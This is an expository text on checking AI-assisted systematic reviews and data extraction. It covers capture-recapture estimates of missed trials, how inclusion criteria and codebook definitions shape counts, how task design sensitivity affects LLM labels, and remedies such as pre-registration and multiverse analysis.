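A second search can recover some of the missing trials and also help to estimate how many remain. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. For two searches,

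estimated total = found by the first × found by the second / found by both

Suppose the table lists 400 eligible trials. A second team searches different databases, screens the results independently and finds 300 eligible trials, 240 of which are already in the table. The table therefore has 80% of the trials the second team found. If it also has 80% of all eligible trials, there are 400 / 0.8 = 500 in total. The two teams together found 460, which leaves about 40 that neither found.

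The formula assumes that finding a trial in one search doesn't make the other more likely to find it. In practice, both searches tend to find reports with clear titles in large databases and miss obscure ones. That makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the overlap were 270 instead of 240, the estimate would fall to 444. Two AI agents that use the same search engine would give especially poor evidence of the total, because both would miss whatever the engine doesn't index.

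With more than two searches, Chao's estimator uses the trials that were hard to find:

missing trials ≈ (found by exactly one search)² / (2 × found by exactly two searches)

When many trials turn up in only one search, there are probably others that no search found. If 60 trials turned up in only one search and 45 in exactly two, about 60² / (2 × 45) = 40 are still missing. This estimate is best read as a minimum, since some trials may be much harder to find than the rest.

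*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the idea within a collection to decide when reviewers can stop reading. The researchers tested rules that end the review when estimated recall reaches the target, and more cautious rules that use the estimate's 95% confidence interval. In simulations, one of the less cautious rules best combined recall and saved work among the rules based on such estimates. The same method could estimate how many eligible trials remain among the 4,600 rejected reports, but it can't estimate how many lie outside the 5,000 candidates unless some of the searches go beyond them.

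The accepted reports can point to missing ones. Forrest suggests using AI to look for documents that a company's files mention but the company didn't hand over, for periods with suspiciously few documents, and for items that appear in public records but not in the files. An AI system could similarly list every trial that the 400 reports cite and check which ones are absent from the candidates. A registry, where researchers record trials before they have results, can serve the same purpose as an auditor's shipping documents, although some registered trials never lead to a published report.

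If these checks find too many gaps to fill, narrowing the claim is safer. "Of the 400 trials our search and screening found, 208 named a funder" doesn't depend on the missing trials, while "most trials name a funder" does.

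## Wrong inclusion criteria and wrong definitions

Checking a sample of the excluded reports can show that the system misapplied a criterion, for example by mistaking a randomised trial for an observational study and rejecting it. But because the checker judges each report by the same written rules that the system used, the check can't show whether those rules fit the claim.

Suppose that all 400 rows of the trial table are perfect and that screening made no mistakes. The criteria admit only trials published since 2010, perhaps because their author wanted recent evidence, but the claim says that a majority of "trials" name a funder. The criteria left out 150 earlier trials, and 40 of those name a funder. The share for all trials is therefore

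(208 + 40) / (400 + 150) = 248 / 550 = 45%

and the claim is false. The checks described so far would not reveal this. A spot-check of the rows finds no errors, so the correction subtracts zero and leaves the share at 52%. A random sample of 300 of the 4,600 rejected reports would contain about ten of the earlier trials, and the checker would mark all ten as correctly rejected. The checker is deciding whether each report meets the criteria, and nobody is asking whether it describes a trial in the ordinary sense of the word.

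### Whether a free drug counts as funding

A definition that doesn't fit the claim has the same effect on a column. In the earlier example, a company supplies the drugs for a trial but no money. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* lists this as "other support", but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the plans researchers write before a trial, describes free drugs as an indirect form of financial support. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* is stricter and treats a drug trial as "non-industry" only if the article shows no link to a pharmaceutical company, including free medication from the manufacturer.

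Suppose the codebook counts free drugs as funding, and 24 of the 208 "yes" trials name only a company that supplied the drug. If readers take "funder" to mean someone who paid for the trial, the count should be 184, or 46%. Every row is correct according to the codebook, and two checkers using it would agree on all 400 rows.

The same choice can affect another claim even more. Suppose 50 other trials name a charity or a government body as their funder and also thank a company for free drugs. Counting free drugs as industry support would add 74 trials to the number with industry support but only 24 to the number that name a funder, because these 50 already name one.

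### Four definitions of a protest

In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) divide labelling errors into two types. Operationalisation errors come from misapplying a definition, such as by overlooking a funding note. Conceptualisation errors come from an incomplete definition, such as a codebook that doesn't mention free drugs. They argue that language models have drawn attention to operationalisation and tempted researchers to skip defining their terms.

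They illustrate this with four codebooks that political scientists and language researchers use to identify protests in text. ACE comes from a programme on extracting information from text, and ACLED is a hand-coded dataset on violence and protest. CAMEO is a coding scheme used to produce several machine-coded datasets, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records protests in the United States.

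| Case | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | No, requires "a large number" | No, requires at least three | Yes, by implication | Yes, no minimum size |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes, includes riots | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Strike | Yes | No, unless there is also a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not mentioned |
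| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

A news report about angry young people smashing shop windows could therefore count as a protest in one dataset and not in another. Halterman and Keith don't consider any of the four definitions more accurate than the others, since each suits a different purpose. A researcher studying whether peaceful crowds encourage others to oppose a government needs to exclude riots, but one studying unrest in general doesn't.

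Researchers used to discover gaps in their definitions when human annotators asked, for example, whether strikes count as protests or how many people must be present. A language model that receives only the instruction "Classify as protest: yes/no" will return plausible labels even though the instruction leaves such questions open. Halterman and Keith include one of their own earlier studies among the examples. That study used a model to judge whether the police had failed to intervene in communal violence in India, without defining "intervene."

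### Why a better model or a correction doesn't help

Halterman and Keith then simulated a study to test whether better models or statistical corrections could make up for an incomplete codebook. They generated 10,000 documents in which a peaceful protest raised an outcome, such as the vote against the government, by one point, and a violent event lowered it by five. The complete codebook excluded violent events from the definition of a protest, while the incomplete one didn't mention violence.

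Human annotators labelled 1,000 of the simulated documents and followed their codebook perfectly. An AI labelled all 10,000 with some random errors. Halterman and Keith estimated the effect of protests with design-based supervised learning, the correction for comparisons and regressions described earlier, and repeated the simulation 250 times. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates were unbiased, and a more accurate AI made them more precise. With the incomplete codebook, the estimates remained biased even as the AI's error rate approached zero, because the correction relies on the human labels, which had the codebook's flaw.

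The size of the bias from an incomplete codebook depends heavily on how the simulation's annotators treat violent events. With the incomplete codebook, they label every violent event a protest, even one that fails the other tests, such as the minimum number of people. Under the published settings, this changes the estimated effect from one point to about minus half a point. If the annotators had accepted only violent events that passed the other tests, the estimate would have been about 0.95, which is nearly right.

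The simulation estimated an effect, but its settings also imply that about 14.4% of the documents are protests under the complete codebook and 19.4% under the incomplete one. As people labelled more documents using the incomplete codebook, prediction-powered inference would bring the estimated share closer to the incorrect 19.4% and narrow its margin of error.

Giving the complete codebook only to the AI would be no better. Halterman and Keith describe this as a separate mistake, because the correction would then pull good labels toward bad ones.

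They propose two tests of whether a codebook is complete enough. The first is whether it covers every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant. The second is whether two experts, working separately with only the codebook, agree almost perfectly. The second test is easier to run, but a clear rule can pass it without fitting the claim. The rule that excludes trials from before 2010 would pass, since anyone can apply a date.

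### The same definition, but different counts

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* that counts can differ greatly even when the definition is fixed. They had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, always with the same definitions and basic instructions. They varied whether they asked for the two labels separately or together, with either one first, whether they presented tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether they asked for a confidence score. This gave 12 task designs, and they ran each model three times on each design.

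Reiter and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same model and design agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Different designs with the same model agreed less, with a median of 0.76. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Repeated runs can't reveal this spread because each run uses the same interpretation. Suppose one setup labels only open attacks on a group as hate speech and finds it in 20% of tweets, while another also includes casual slurs and finds it in 40%. If each setup gives identical answers every time, both have a kappa of 1 between runs, even though they disagree with each other on a fifth of the tweets.

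Some of the extreme results may come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose average kappa for repeated runs was only 0.46. But larger models also differed. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. A margin of error based only on the number of tweets would be 1.7 points. Including variation between runs, designs and models increases it to 17.7 points.

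Choices that seem practical also changed the counts. Batching cut costs by about 76%, but it lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. With batching, three models labelled more tweets as hate speech and four labelled fewer. Asking for confidence scores raised the share labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

Task design also affects how people label, though less than it affects models. In an earlier experiment, people labeled the same tweets using five versions of the task. Across versions, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for the share of tweets labeled offensive and 2.7 for the share labeled hate speech. For the models, it was 4.6 and 5.1 points across the six designs that, like the human versions, didn't ask for confidence scores. The comparison is approximate because the human and AI versions differed in other ways. Testing a task on people also doesn't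 predict how models will react. Asking for both labels together led people to label fewer tweets as offensive and the models to label more.

A random sample of human labels can correct much of the spread between models, but not the variation of about three points between versions of the human task. The problem is probably smaller for a field such as "names a funder", and Reiter and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to more objective tasks. Still, they recommend running at least two reasonable designs on the same items, which is cheap. Labelling the 3,000 tweets three times cost about $12 with GPT-5.4 and less than a dollar with GPT-4o-mini, even without batching.

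Changing the question can also change the labels. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, repeatedly asked a model to choose between two business plans. Asking which was more likely to succeed and which was the better idea gave almost the same results, but asking which was better written shifted them by 12 to 13 points. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the startup's founder shifted them by 85 points. The test used only one pair of texts, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for others.

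In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) changed only the model. They had eight models score pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, using the original study's scoring guide. The estimated benefit of the programme ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 when people scored the essays. In a second study, about Russian state television, some models reversed the original finding. Anyone who publishes a count should therefore name the model and the task design as well as the codebook.

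### Putting the criteria in the claim

The easiest remedy is again to narrow the claim, this time by stating the criteria and the definition, as in "Of 400 randomised trials published since 2010, 208 (52%) named a funder or a supplier of free drugs."

Stating the inclusion criteria with a count takes only a few extra words, but someone who quotes the result may drop them. It also doesn't help a reader who wanted to know about all trials. The author can state only the criteria they know about, so if the system skipped reports in other languages without anyone deciding that it should, the stated criteria won't include that restriction.

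### Fixing the criteria before extraction

Once the table exists, anyone can recount it from 2005, 2010 or 2015 in seconds and keep the starting year that gives a majority. Every version would pass a spot-check. Camuffo and colleagues warn of the same temptation when choosing prompts, and Baumann and colleagues' study of "LLM hacking" showed how often it could succeed. Writing down the criteria and definitions before extraction, and publishing them with a date, makes such choices visible.

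Systematic reviewers already publish plans, called protocols, but some still depart from them after seeing the data. *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* compared 288 reviews with their protocols and found a changed outcome measure in 64 (22%). Of the 28 review leaders who could recall why a main outcome had changed, eight had made the change after they knew all the results. These were changes to what the reviews measured, not to which studies they included.

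Changes to inclusion criteria seem to be common in some fields and rare in others. *Comparison of Reporting and Transparency in Published Protocols and Publications* examined 35 umbrella reviews, which summarise other reviews, and found that the criteria in 31 of them (89%) didn't match the protocol. Only five of the 13 reviews with a mismatch about participants explained it. But *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found discrepancies of any kind in only 29 of 129 reviews of light therapy, and just one involved the eligibility of participants. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the umbrella study also counted it as a mismatch when the published review left out a description that was in the protocol.

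A more basic objection is that people often don't know what their criteria should be until they have seen examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine people grading language model outputs and found that grading changed the criteria they were using, which the study calls criteria drift. Some added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but decided after seeing the outputs that most was enough. One participant said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

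That advice is compatible with fixing the criteria in advance. Whoever builds the trial table can read 20 or 30 reports, revise the codebook, and freeze it before the full extraction, when nobody knows the total. If a later report reveals a gap, they can record the change and apply it to every row. As the proper-noun example also shows, someone who revises a definition while looking at the extractor's answers may loosen it until the extractor's mistakes count as correct, so it is better to revise it from the sources alone.

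Fixing criteria early prevents people from choosing them to suit the result, but it doesn't make the criteria right. The 2010 rule would still have been wrong if it had been published a year in advance.

### Asking a second person what the claim means

A second person who has seen only the claim, not the table or the existing criteria, can write down which trials should count and what "names a funder" means. If they don't mention a date, the conflict with the 2010 rule is obvious.

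*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compared two research centres that received the same aims and the same patient data from 17 trials of a bone-growth protein used in spinal surgery. Neither centre knew the other's methods. Their inclusion criteria were similar, and both analysed the same 11 randomised trials, though one centre also obtained and included data from another trial. They differed more in how they grouped the trials. One centre combined all the surgical techniques and found that the protein significantly increased the rate of successful bone fusion, while the other analysed the techniques separately and found no significant increase.

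The two centres had started from a detailed list of aims that the organisers had already adjusted after hearing from both, so agreement on criteria would probably be lower for a one-sentence claim. Other reviews of similar questions have overlapped less. *The art and science of study identification* (Rosen and Suhami, 2016) examined two reviews about protecting children from tobacco smoke that appeared at the same time but included different studies. *How explicable are differences between reviews* looked at reviews of programmes to increase physical activity and usually found a reason why one review had left out a study that another included, such as the study's design or the outcome it measured. It concluded that small differences in scope, as well as weak searches, might explain the limited overlap.

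The two centres in the spinal surgery project took about eight months to turn the data into draft reports. Writing a second set of criteria is far less work, perhaps an hour for the trial table. Settling the disagreements may take longer. Two people from the same field may still make the same assumption.

An AI system is a weaker substitute for the second person. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 AI agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The agents often chose different measures, but they all used the same basic statistical approach, and none used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this uniformity. When the agents saw five highly rated reports, many of their differences disappeared, largely because they copied the reports. A second reader, human or AI,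 should therefore not see the first set of criteria.

### Reading cases near the boundary

Another remedy is to read reports that the criteria only just admitted or only just rejected, and to ask whether an ordinary person would expect the claim to cover each trial, rather than whether the system followed the rule. If the pipeline records a reason for every rejection, the reader can sample a few reports for each reason. One report marked "published before 2010" would be enough to expose the problem. For the funding field, the reader would look at "yes" rows that mention only a gift of drugs and at "no" rows that thank a company for other help.

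Comparing the included and excluded sources can show that a rule is inconsistent as well as too narrow. *The fraternal birth-order effect as a statistical artefact* discusses an earlier review of whether gay men tend to have more older brothers. That review excluded one of the largest available samples because sexual orientation had been inferred from same-sex marriage. Yet it included studies that classified men by their physical arousal, and others that called children as young as two "prehomosexual" because adults had rated their behaviour as feminine. There were reasons for these choices, but another researcher could reasonably have reversed them and obtained a different result.

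A person can read a few dozen reports in a day or so. Reading them can reveal a problem but not how many trials it affects, because the reports aren't a random sample. It also can't reveal a criterion built into the search, because trials that the search never found were neither included nor excluded.

### Recounting under every defensible set of criteria

When several definitions are reasonable, the pipeline can report the count under each of them. Researchers call this multiverse analysis. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions that could have gone another way, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the analysis for each one left.

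The trial table has at least three such decisions: which years to cover, whether free drugs count as funding, and whether to include trials that state they had no funding. Suppose that 12 of the trials since 2010 and 3 of the earlier ones state they had no funding, and that 5 of the 40 earlier "yes" trials name only a supplier of free drugs. Together, these three decisions give eight possible counts.

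| Trials in the denominator | Free drugs count as funding | Only money counts |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2010 | 208 / 400 = 52.0% | 184 / 400 = 46.0% |
| Since 2010, except unfunded trials | 208 / 388 = 53.6% | 184 / 388 = 47.4% |
| All years | 248 / 550 = 45.1% | 219 / 550 = 39.8% |
| All years, except unfunded trials | 248 / 535 = 46.4% | 219 / 535 = 40.9% |

Only two of the eight counts show a majority. Some of the definitions may fit the claim much better than others, so this doesn't mean the claim has a 25% chance of being true. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) follows a rule from the psychologists Del Giudice and Gangestad that a multiverse analysis should compare only measures that seem equally valid for the same concept. If the claim is about trials in general, the counts since 2010 don't belong in the comparison, and the other four all contradict it. If it is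 about trials since 2010, the answer depends only on whether free drugs count.

Some published conclusions hold up under different analysis choices. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study of how much news outlets in different countries covered China, based on 1.5 million articles. One decision was whether an article needed one matching keyword or ten to count as coverage. Across 144 combinations of six decisions, the link between trade with China and coverage was always positive, though some estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. *Meta-analyzing intelligence and religiosity associations* listed 576 combinations, but only 192 included more than one study. Of those, 135 showed a significant negative association and none showed a significant positive one.

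Other conclusions depend on a single definition. Gao and Xiao built a system in which one AI agent lists the possible choices in a published study, a second rejects the invalid ones, and others run and check the remaining combinations. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal. For one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of the combinations that used the paper's definition of the outcome, but in 2% of those that used an alternative.

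The system took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time and cost a median of $56 per paper. The trial table could be quicker to recount if it had separate fields for the year, money and free drugs, because each new count would be a short query. With only a "names a funder" field, the extractor has to reread every report for each new definition. Including the earlier trials means extracting another 150 rows whichever fields the table has.

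Linde and colleagues acknowledge that someone can also choose the alternatives to suit the result. They suggest testing a small number of important choices and publishing the list beforehand. Gao and Xiao point out that an option nobody thinks of never enters the analysis. If everyone involved assumes that "trials" means recent trials, all the combinations will share that mistake.

### Criteria that prose would hide

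Defenders of the table can reply that these problems are worse without it. A sentence such as "most trials name a funder" also depends on inclusion criteria and a definition of "funder", but the reader can't see them. With the table, a reader can sort the rows by year and notice that none is earlier than 2010, or search for quotes that thank drug companies, and can recount the rows if they disagree with a choice.

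This is a strong argument for publishing the table along with the codebook and the list of rejected reports. But readers can see only the choices that someone wrote down. If the codebook gives only the field name "names a funder", the model supplies its own definition, and every row may follow a rule that nobody has read. Readers also have to examine the published files. In the ten papers that Gao and Xiao examined, the text mostly didn't mention the choices that could do most to overturn the conclusion. The agents could test those choices because the journal had published the data and code.
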